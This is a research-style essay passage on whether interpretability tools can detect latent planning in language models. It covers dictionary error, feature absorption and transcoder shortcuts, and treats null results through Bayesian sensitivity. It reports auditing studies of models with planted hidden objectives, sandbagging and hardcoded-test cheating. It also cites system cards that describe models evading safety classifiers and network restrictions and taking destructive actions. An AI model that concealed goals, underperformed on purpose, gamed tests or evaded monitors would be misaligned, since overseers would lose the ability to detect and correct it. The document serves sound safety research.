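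Researchers have also disputed whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee found in 2024 that inserting a reconstruction raised a model's loss more than a random change of the same size. Later work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. This comparison is fairer because a model probably ignores many of the directions a purely random change could take. It suggests that reconstruction errors do about as much damage as ordinary differences between inputs, so it would still be unsafe to assume that they contain nothing important.

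Some of what a dictionary misses in one layer may become visible in another. In preliminary experiments, researchers gave Gemma-2-2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. When they replaced most of the dictionary's errors at the last word with average values, the model lost nearly all of its ability to choose the right verb form. Returning three features in each of layers 16 to 21 to their original values restored this ability completely. The errors therefore seem to carry information that feeds these later features, although they may have other effects. If a plan worked like this, researchers might find its later effects but be unable to trace them back to where the plan formed.

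### Why rare concepts need larger dictionaries

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours the ones that reduce the average error most. If a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens and adds a component of squared length m² to the activation, giving it a feature can reduce the mean squared error by at most

p × m²

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reduce average reconstruction error, so learning a concept that appears on one token in a thousand helps 10,000 times as much as learning an equally strong concept that appears on one in ten million. Engels and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet which found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurred predicted whether an autoencoder had learned it.

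Rare concepts are so numerous that covering them takes a large dictionary. If the second most common concept appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, a dictionary that learns concepts in order of frequency would need ten times as many features to reach concepts ten times rarer. It would also need enough training data. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest Haiku dictionary on about 16 billion tokens, in which a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur only about 16 times.

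Gao and colleagues measured how slowly the error falls for autoencoders trained on GPT-4. With n features in total and 32 active at a time, their fitted formula works out to

reconstruction error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

By this formula, a dictionary with 131,072 features has an error of about 42%, and one with 16.8 million features has an error of about 30%. Halving the first term takes around 70 times as many features. The second term, 0.20, doesn't shrink as features are added, though it falls slightly if more are allowed to be active at once. This value comes from fitting a curve, so it may not hold for much larger dictionaries or other training methods. The researchers suggest that some of the activation may have a structure that sparse features represent poorly, or may be noise.

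Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary of a given size will tend to explain less of a larger model. A dictionary's stated size can also overstate how many features it uses, because many stop activating during training. They mention a 34-million-feature dictionary in which only 12 million features were still in use. Their methods reduced the unused share to 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary.

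These results apply to the poems for which Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words. A dictionary is likely to have a feature for a common word such as "rabbit", but less likely to have one for an unusual word or for a complicated aim that the model represents only in rare situations. A larger dictionary would find some of the missing plans, but researchers couldn't tell from its size or its average error whether it had found them all.

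### When features are too specific

Some of the new features in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of features that the smaller one already had, rather than features for new concepts. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, one feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra, geometry and so on.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model write "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with this word, and no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew. A researcher who suppressed one feature for "during" and saw little change could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent the word in advance, even though other features for it were still active. Grouping features into supernodes helps, but the groups depend on the researchers' judgement and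 may leave some features out.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the general features. A feature may seem to represent one clear concept but fail to activate on some examples of it because a more specific feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and finds it in hundreds of autoencoders for language models. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

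Absorption happens because it makes the description sparser. Suppose a model represents a rabbit by adding a direction for "animal" to a direction for "rabbit", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A dictionary could describe this in two ways:

| Description | Active features | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "rabbit" as separate features | 2 | λ(1 + 1) = 2λ |
| One "rabbit" feature that includes "animal" | 1 | λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ |

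A sparse dictionary can describe a rabbit activation with separate "animal" and "rabbit" features, or with a single "rabbit" feature that also encodes "animal". Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the one with a single feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate for rabbits but still activates for animals that have no feature of their own. According to *A is for Absorption*, rewarding sparsity has this effect whenever concepts form a hierarchy, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary isn't enough to prevent it.

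Absorption could seriously mislead a search for planning. The most useful feature to find would be a general one, such as "a word the model intends to write later", because someone could monitor it across many tasks. But specific features for common planned words might absorb it, so that the general feature doesn't activate when the model plans those words. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss these cases, even though the feature does represent planning. Using a smaller dictionary would reduce splitting but leave more of the computation unexplained. Researchers have proposed dictionaries that represent concepts at several levels of generality, and Ameisen and colleagues expect that something like this will be necessary.

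Labels can also be wrong, even when the features are good. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled features by looking at texts that activated them, and took one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5. When they tested every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The original label described what usually came next rather than what the feature detected. Researchers can't test every case of planning this way, so a feature labelled "planned rhyme" could mean something narrower, such as a word that often ends lines on a certain subject.

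### Would perfect reconstruction be enough?

A dictionary with no reconstruction error could still describe the wrong computation. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary that has a separate feature for every possible activation and uses only one at a time. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

A more realistic problem is that different computations can agree on all the inputs that researchers tested. For example, suppose x and y are always 0 or 1. Both of these formulas give 1 when x and y are both 1, and 0 otherwise:

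- x × y
- the larger of 0 and x + y − 1

At x = y = 0.5, however, the first formula gives 0.25 and the second gives 0. Someone who fitted the wrong formula would have no error on the original data but would make wrong predictions about new inputs. Even if the formulas agreed everywhere, they would describe different steps. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found several valid circuit explanations for the small networks they studied.

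Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the steps in an explanation match the model's internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues emphasise that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. They train their dictionaries on varied text and require them to match every layer, which should help, but they still have to check each explanation by changing something inside the model and comparing the effect with the explanation's prediction.

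In one check, researchers removed each feature in an attribution graph, one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares rankings, so features with more influence in the graph tended to have larger effects, but it doesn't measure what share of the connections were correct. The comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

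Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is almost automatic because, if attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the weights used to draw the graph. If a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C, then suppressing A will weaken B almost by construction. It is more informative to check whether C changes too.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 in their summary and between 0.6 and 0.8 in their more detailed results. A similarity of 1 would mean that both effects had exactly the same direction. If the two effects are equal in size, a similarity of 0.8 means that their squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared size of either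 effect, which is roughly the error they report.

Agreement between the local replacement model and the original model got worse with every further layer. The direction of the intervention effects drifted gradually, while their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. So a larger dictionary can reconstruct activations better but predict the results of some interventions slightly less well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model leaves out the original model's rescaling. They held attention fixed in both models, so the test doesn't show how well the explanation would hold up if attention could change.

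Interventions such as the one on "rabbit" can succeed despite these results because they are much easier tests to pass. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. They also try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. To suppress a mechanism, they often have to set its features to a negative multiple of their normal value, when setting them to zero should have been enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments are good evidence that a mechanism exists but weak evidence that the graph describes all of its steps.

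### Why training can reward shortcuts

Cross-layer transcoders in particular can miss intermediate steps. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, after which features for the two places reinforced each other. This is more than a single concept being repeated, but the cross-layer version doesn't show it. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does the same thing, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

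The sparsity penalty may encourage such omissions. For each feature i, the cross-layer transcoder pays

λ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the feature's activation, c is a constant and Wᵢ joins together everything the feature writes to different layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the length of Wᵢ is √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. For small values, where tanh is nearly a straight line, the single feature therefore costs half as much. For large values, tanh levels off at 1, and the single feature costs a quarter as much. Once an early feature is active, it is cheap for it to write the results of later steps as well.

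A small network with a known mechanism shows what can happen. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and works out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Here ReLU(x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a differs from b, either e or f is 1. If c differs from d, either g or h is 1. The final result is 1 only if both conditions hold, so the network needs two steps.

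Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs to a two-layer network. It reproduced both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, the answer disappears if the second layer can't receive the first layer's results. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced the network perfectly, and it kept both steps.

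An unfaithful explanation can match the network on all 16 inputs and still make wrong predictions on others, so faithfulness matters even if we care only about predictions. If a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, then e is 3 and the network's final result is 2. Someone who thought the network was a lookup table for those four cases would expect 0, because c and d are the same. This input is artificial, but it shows why knowing the intermediate steps can help with unfamiliar inputs.

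The more serious objection is that lookup tables are unusually cheap here. A network with 16 possible inputs needs only a few table entries, while a language model would need an enormous number. Training might therefore favour the real steps in most cases, and evidence from language models is mixed:

- In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way spread their features much more evenly.
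- In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the measured contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers when researchers used a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily through the network.
- An informal experiment on Qwen 3 changed the penalty so that writing to extra layers cost more. This made little difference to how the features were distributed, so the cost of writing to several layers may not be the main cause.

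One would expect the concentration in early layers if transcoders skip steps, but also if the model forms many concepts early and keeps repeating them. Cross-layer transcoders were designed for the second case. Without knowing the true mechanism, researchers can't tell from these totals how much of each is happening.

The two kinds of transcoder can also support different conclusions about the same text. Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders showed that a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to this prediction. The feature also activated in unrelated lists, and suppressing it made the model favour "selling". Researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence. The interventions are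 good evidence that the general feature affects the output, but they don't show that every other step in the per-layer graph is right.

### What shortcuts could do to evidence about planning

Backward planning depends on intermediate steps, such as the "rabbit" features that led the model to write "like" in the carrot couplet. A transcoder might skip this step and connect "grab it" directly to both "like" and "rabbit". The graph would then look like two learned associations and would not show that the model had chosen the ending first. The same problem could affect a longer plan, or one in which the model compares several endings, because a transcoder that maps inputs directly to outputs would leave out the comparison.

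A shortcut could also make a plan seem to form earlier than it does. Suppose the model computes a rhyme gradually over 20 layers. A dictionary feature in layer 2 might respond to the prompt and write the finished rhyme into layer 20. Someone reading the graph might then place the plan in layer 2, although the original model has not yet computed the rhyme at that point.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed what Claude 3.5 Haiku itself wrote, so a step missing from the transcoder can't explain the main result for that model. A missing step is more likely to mislead researchers when a graph contains no planning features, because they then have nothing obvious to suppress. They could compare the graph with one from per-layer transcoders, or block the information passing between two layers and see whether the behaviour persists. If it doesn't, the later layer was probably using an intermediate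 result that the graph left out.

### Using neurons instead

Researchers can avoid dictionary error entirely by describing the MLP layers in terms of the model's own neurons. In a simple MLP, leaving out constant terms, the output is exactly

MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(uⱼ · x) vⱼ

where neuron j reads direction uⱼ and writes direction vⱼ, and σ is the layer's nonlinear function. The neurons' contributions add up to the true output, so there is nothing left over for an error node to represent. There is also no separately trained network that could learn a shortcut.

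*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges one of the usual objections to analysing neurons directly, that too many take part in a behaviour for anyone to follow. If a small set of neurons is enough to account for a behaviour, researchers may not need a dictionary to find the circuit. They would still need to work out what each neuron is doing, and the other usual objection is that each one responds to several unrelated things.

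Ameisen and colleagues compared their dictionaries with neurons on the 18-layer model and found that the dictionaries did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. But they set all weakly active neurons to zero, which introduces an error that the full set of neurons doesn't have. The comparison therefore measures which method gives the best short description. They still expect graphs built from raw neurons to produce useful findings.

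A short description made of neurons can also leave out a plan. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the score of a rhyming word, while a thousand others each add 0.01. The five are easy to find and contribute 5 in total. The thousand contribute 10, but a rule that drops every contribution below 0.1 would remove all of them. Unlike an error node, the missing part consists of known neurons, so researchers can later test them as a group. They would still have to recognise that the group carried a plan, which is difficult if each neuron also does many other things.

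Examining neurons would be especially useful for poems in which a dictionary shows no planned word. If swapping the model's whole state at the newline changed the rhyme, researchers could look for the smallest group of neurons there that controls the rhyme. Finding one would mean the dictionary had missed a plan or some other source of the rhyme. Otherwise, attention might be carrying the rhyme from an earlier word.

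## What does it show when a search finds no other planning?

If researchers search a model for planning beyond the known cases and find none, how strongly that result counts against further planning depends on the search's sensitivity, which is the probability that it would have found such planning if there were any.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update. Let p be the probability that further planning exists, as judged before the search, and let s be the sensitivity. If the search never reports planning that isn't there, the probability after a null result (finding nothing) is

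p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p))

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 models have further planning, so p is 30%. A search with 25% sensitivity finds the planning in 75 of the 300 and misses it in 225. It also finds nothing in the 700 models that have none. Of the 925 models with a null result, 225 have further planning, which is 24%. A search with 95% sensitivity would miss only 15, so 15 of the 715 models with a null result, or 2%, would have further planning.

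| Sensitivity (invented) | After a null result, starting from 30% | After a null result, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 75% | 10% | 69% |
| 95% | 2% | 31% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic for broad claims. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways behind almost every prompt they studied, and Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task. If they are right, a large model very probably plans somewhere nobody has looked. A starting value of 30% is better suited to a narrower claim, such as the claim that a model has a second way of planning couplets.

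Lindsey and colleagues judge their own method similarly when they consider how it might contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the method found no problem, they write, this would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one. They don't quantify the update. The fall from 30% to 24% is one example of a modest update, but the 25% chance of detection it assumes is unrelated to their remark that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. A method could explain a quarter of prompts well and still reveal far more or far less than a quarter of hidden plans.

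The formula also assumes no false alarms. If a search reports planning in 25% of the models that have it and in 25% of those that don't, a null result leaves the probability at 30%. Researchers therefore need to test a method on models both with and without the planning they are looking for.

### Does searching again help?

Repeating a weak search can help a lot if the attempts miss for unrelated reasons. If further planning existed, ten independent searches with 25% sensitivity would all miss it with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Ten null results would lower the probability of further planning from 30% to about 2%, much as a single null result from a search with 95% sensitivity would.

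If all ten searches miss for the same reason, the last nine null results add no evidence, and the probability stays at 24%. In an intermediate case, there is a 50% chance that any further plan is of a kind that none of the searches can detect, and otherwise each search has an even chance of finding it. Each search still has 25% sensitivity on its own, but ten null results lower the probability only to 18%, and a thousand more would barely change it.

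Different searches for planning can miss it for the same reasons. Two attribution graphs built from the same dictionary lack the same features, and both omit how the model computed its attention patterns. Ranking features by influence may be another shared weakness. Hanna and Ameisen found that features for the planned noun did not carry a large share of the influence on "a" or "an", even when the model got "an" right. They think much of the rest comes from features that promote both articles. A researcher who examined only the most influential features could therefore miss the ones that determined which article the model used.

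It is therefore better to combine methods that depend on different assumptions, such as a dictionary search and a swap of the model's whole state at the newline. Both would still miss a plan that the chosen prompts never elicit.

Researchers can also strengthen a null result with a positive control, a case where the same method does find what they are looking for. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in their couplets, but they had found planning in the *a/an* task using the same kind of dictionary on the same models. Their tools can therefore detect some planning in Qwen-3. But the article comes right before the planned noun, while a rhyme may be eight or more tokens away, and a plan held over that distance might take a different form. Their automatic rule for the *a/an* task accepted a feature if it promoted the planned word, or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts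 that activated the feature most, and a plan held as a general theme could fail both tests.

### What a sample of prompts can rule out

Even a perfect search applies only to the prompts researchers run. If further planning occurs on a share r of prompts, 1,000 random prompts will all miss it with probability

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a search would find other planning in a fraction r of prompts, the chance that it finds none in 1,000 random prompts is (1 − r)^1000, which equals 5% when r is about 0.3%. So if the search finds none, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3% for prompts of that kind. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. Samples in planning research are often much smaller. Lindsey and colleagues injected planned words into 25 poems, and a search of that many poems that found no case would give a bound of about 11%.

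The bound is weaker if the search can miss a plan on a prompt where it occurs. For example, if the search had a 25% chance of detecting the plan on each such prompt, and misses were independent, 1,000 null results would limit the rate to about 1.2% instead of 0.3%. If the search can't detect this kind of plan at all, null results put no limit on how often it occurs.

A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 cases in a million conversations. Researchers would need about three million prompts to lower the bound to one in a million. A sample of couplets, however large, can't give a bound for code, because the calculation assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the prompts in question. If a model plans in a certain way only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and no prompt in the sampled population contains it, the sample can't show whether the model plans that way.

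Researchers can improve their chances of finding a suspected plan by writing prompts that they think will bring it out. This is a sensible way to search, but those prompts aren't a random sample of ordinary use, so the 0.3% bound doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted objectives

The calculations need a value for sensitivity, which researchers can estimate by planting something in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

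Three successes out of four is encouraging but gives a very imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, which covers nearly the whole range in the first table. Human teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

AI agents can repeat a search independently because each run starts afresh. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

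If runs failed independently, four runs with a 13% success rate each would have a 43% chance of at least one success. If "many" means substantially more than four, either the agents tended to fail together or the process that combined their findings sometimes discarded the right answer. These rates may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used this challenge while developing it.

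In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of targets. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

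The next table puts the success rates into the earlier formula, again with an invented starting probability of 30%. The last column is only an illustration, because none of the planted behaviours was latent planning and the benchmark measures only how often the agent finds a behaviour that is present.

| Search | Success rate | After a null result, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 25% |
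| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 22% |
| Average over all tools, easiest models | 51.3% | 17% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 15% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 5% |

The easiest models learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker kind of training against confession, while the hardest learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger kind. In the best tool overall, an auxiliary model writes varied openings and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. This tool doesn't examine the target's internals.

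Tools that examine or alter the internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders, the tools closest to those used in planning research, gave little benefit on any type of model.

Averages like these hide large differences between behaviours. Using only chat, the agent discovered a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. Adding summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds probing conversations with a model, lowered the first figure to 37 and raised the second to 41. For a model biased against AI regulation, adding a sparse autoencoder to chat raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16. Because a method's success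 rate varies so much between behaviours, someone who doesn't know what kind of plan to expect can't tell which rate applies.

One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped an agent find this behavior. Most of them read the activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't mention Anthropic. The agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had a tool that made the model write users' messages, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Success in this case depended on finding the right kind of input.

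A search can also turn up evidence that the investigator doesn't recognise. When a model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. If a tool shows evidence of a plan 80% of the time and the investigator understands that evidence half of the time (again, invented values), the whole search has a sensitivity of 40%. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably understand the evidence more often.

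False alarms were a serious problem in another experiment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. At first the team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the two underperforming ones, so the only model it cleared was underperforming. After a second phase, in which the team could train the models, it had two right. Taylor and colleagues offer no quantitative guarantees because they had so few models and a single team.

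### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model briefly on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, interpretable part of the model's representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed more diffusely. But a model's ability to plan rhymes probably developed alongside thousands of other abilities during pretraining, and there may be no earlier version of the model that differs only in lacking it.

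Investigators in AuditBench have other advantages. The agent is instructed to identify a planted behaviour, so it has a reason to keep looking. The researchers also chose behaviours they could describe in a sentence. A plan that arose in training may have no such description, and may cause no strange behaviour that would draw attention to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet about the starving rabbit, for example, looks the same whether the model planned the ending or improvised it.

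Planted behaviours may in some ways be harder to find than natural ones. The planted models were trained not to confess, whereas a model that plans its rhymes has presumably had no training to hide this. Taylor and colleagues point out that directly training a model to underperform may make the problem harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. But this mostly affects searches that question the model or read its reasoning. For a search through a model's activations, it seems to matter more that narrow training is easy to find, so success rates on planted behaviours are more likely to overstate than understate how well the search detects naturally occurring plans.

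Researchers could measure more directly how often a search detects planning that is present. They might train a model to choose the last word of a line by a secret rule, confirm with activation patching that it chooses the word in advance, and ask other researchers to find the mechanism. They could also use planning that arose naturally. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline often redirects the rhyme. Researchers could search the couplets where this works using only a sparse dictionary, and the share in which they found the rhyme would be an estimate of the dictionary's sensitivity. This estimate would also help to interpret the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word, but it would be less informative about plans that patching fails to detect.

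### Will the tools become sensitive enough?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the work on self-repair, argued in 2025 that interpretability probably won't provide highly reliable evidence that a powerful model isn't deceptive. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that sparse dictionaries leave errors, that researchers can't easily tell how much they have missed, and that failing to find deception is much weaker evidence than finding it. Nanda doesn't think testing a model's behaviour is reliable enough either. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

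Some people at Anthropic are more optimistic. Lindsey and colleagues say the gaps in their understanding are too large to guarantee that a powerful model is safe, but they believe they can close these gaps by working on the known limitations of their methods. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

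Part of this disagreement is about how much sensitivity is enough. A method that finds 60% of problems does detect most of them. But if there was a 30% chance of a problem before the search, there is still about a 15% chance after the method finds nothing. A null result like this might be useful alongside other evidence, but few people would accept it as assurance about a dangerous capability. The optimists could therefore meet Amodei's goal, and Nanda could still be right that interpretability doesn't provide high reliability.

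The rest of the disagreement is about how quickly the tools will improve, and tests with planted behaviours offer some evidence. Anthropic found that interpretability tools were important in solving the hidden-objective challenge, which favours the optimists. But on AuditBench's hardest models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. For now the evidence supports Nanda. The optimists would have a much stronger case if new tools produced large gains on models like these, and on plans that nobody had planted.

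Nanda's recommendation has a weakness. Several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail in different situations, but behavioural tests and internal searches can both miss a plan when no one tries a prompt that elicits it.

### Internal evidence in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, tests and risks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It refers to a separate risk report for the reasoning. (Anthropic has since released another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews.)

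Much of the public case for Opus 5.5 concerns its behaviour. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes an automated behavioural audit, which places the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, as its most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic says it has broadened its testing to include longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the testing "still has limits".

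The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its analyses of the model's internals after the behavioural results, in a section on the reliability of the assessment. This suggests that the analyses are mainly meant to check whether the behavioural results can be trusted, since a model might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. The summary relies on the behavioural audit and on monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic, and does not claim that the model lacks latent planning.

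That monitoring detected occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 completions would have at least a 90% chance of containing none.

Internal evidence can be stronger when it shows that something is present than when a search finds nothing. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware these actions were transgressive. Researchers can support a finding like this without understanding the whole model, but they need to have interpreted the relevant activations correctly.

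Anthropic's argument against undiscovered problems combines several kinds of evidence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour pervasively is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four supporting reasons:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that were adversarially designed
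- the specific training that the current models received
- the results of its alignment assessment

Anthropic says each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the four together make it "very unlikely". As with the ten searches, combining them works best if they don't share a flaw. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both the current assessment and the record of earlier models, because both depend partly on tests.

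*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, raises a similar concern about the evaluators. Many belong to the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique also notes that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, which would include latent planning. It concludes that the card states some verdicts with more confidence than the methods justify, but it does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

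Behaviour outside the planned tests has also changed Anthropic's conclusions. In July the company rated overall alignment risk as "very low". In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" because of newly discovered incidents.

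## Can the absence of other planning be proved?

A search that finds no further planning makes it less likely that any exists, but doesn't rule it out. A proof would rule it out only for the cases the proof covers, which for latent planning would have to include every internal representation and every input.

Researchers can't check such a claim by running every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that ran a billion billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years. Researchers would also have to intervene on the model's internal states for each prompt, because its output alone doesn't show whether it planned.

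A practical proof has to replace most of this checking with knowledge of the network, such as how its weights work or how many steps it can take.

### Reverse engineering a whole network

If researchers understood every part of a network from its weights, they could check whether each part contributes to planning. They have made the most progress with small networks, including one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone (model-free reinforcement learning), and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to search.

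Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a network of this type plans. They require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. This is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which doesn't require evaluation. Small linear probes could predict from the activations at a single square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. When drawn on the board, these predictions formed several paths that grew at the same time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing the plans. Their description of the algorithm as a parallel search from both ends came from looking at examples.

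In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found much of this algorithm in the weights of a similar network. The network has three recurrent layers, each run three times per move, followed by a final block of about 800,000 parameters that chooses the move. Each recurrent layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. That makes 96 channels, few enough for the researchers to inspect by hand.

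They identified 59 "path channels", most of which represent where a box or the agent will move later. The network builds its plan in these channels using small filters (kernels) that combine values from neighbouring squares:

1. Some kernels read the board and start short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other kernels lengthen each segment, one square at a time. Those for going straight on have larger weights than those for turning, so the network mostly turns only when it can't continue.
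3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Another path can then grow in its place.
4. When two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

To test this account, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, but erasing it from the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box and agent channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 88.1% of cases.

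The account also led to some surprising predictions. The network usually takes the shortest route, but the mechanism suggests that it takes whichever route connects first. When the researchers started it with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. They could also explain why the network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. The plan's activations faded along long paths, and multiplying some of the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 × 25.

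Because this explanation comes from the weights, much of it should apply to any level, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. But it is incomplete. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, which they describe as not very useful. They also can't explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan, or how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. The switching matters a lot here, because choosing which box to push next is part of planning.

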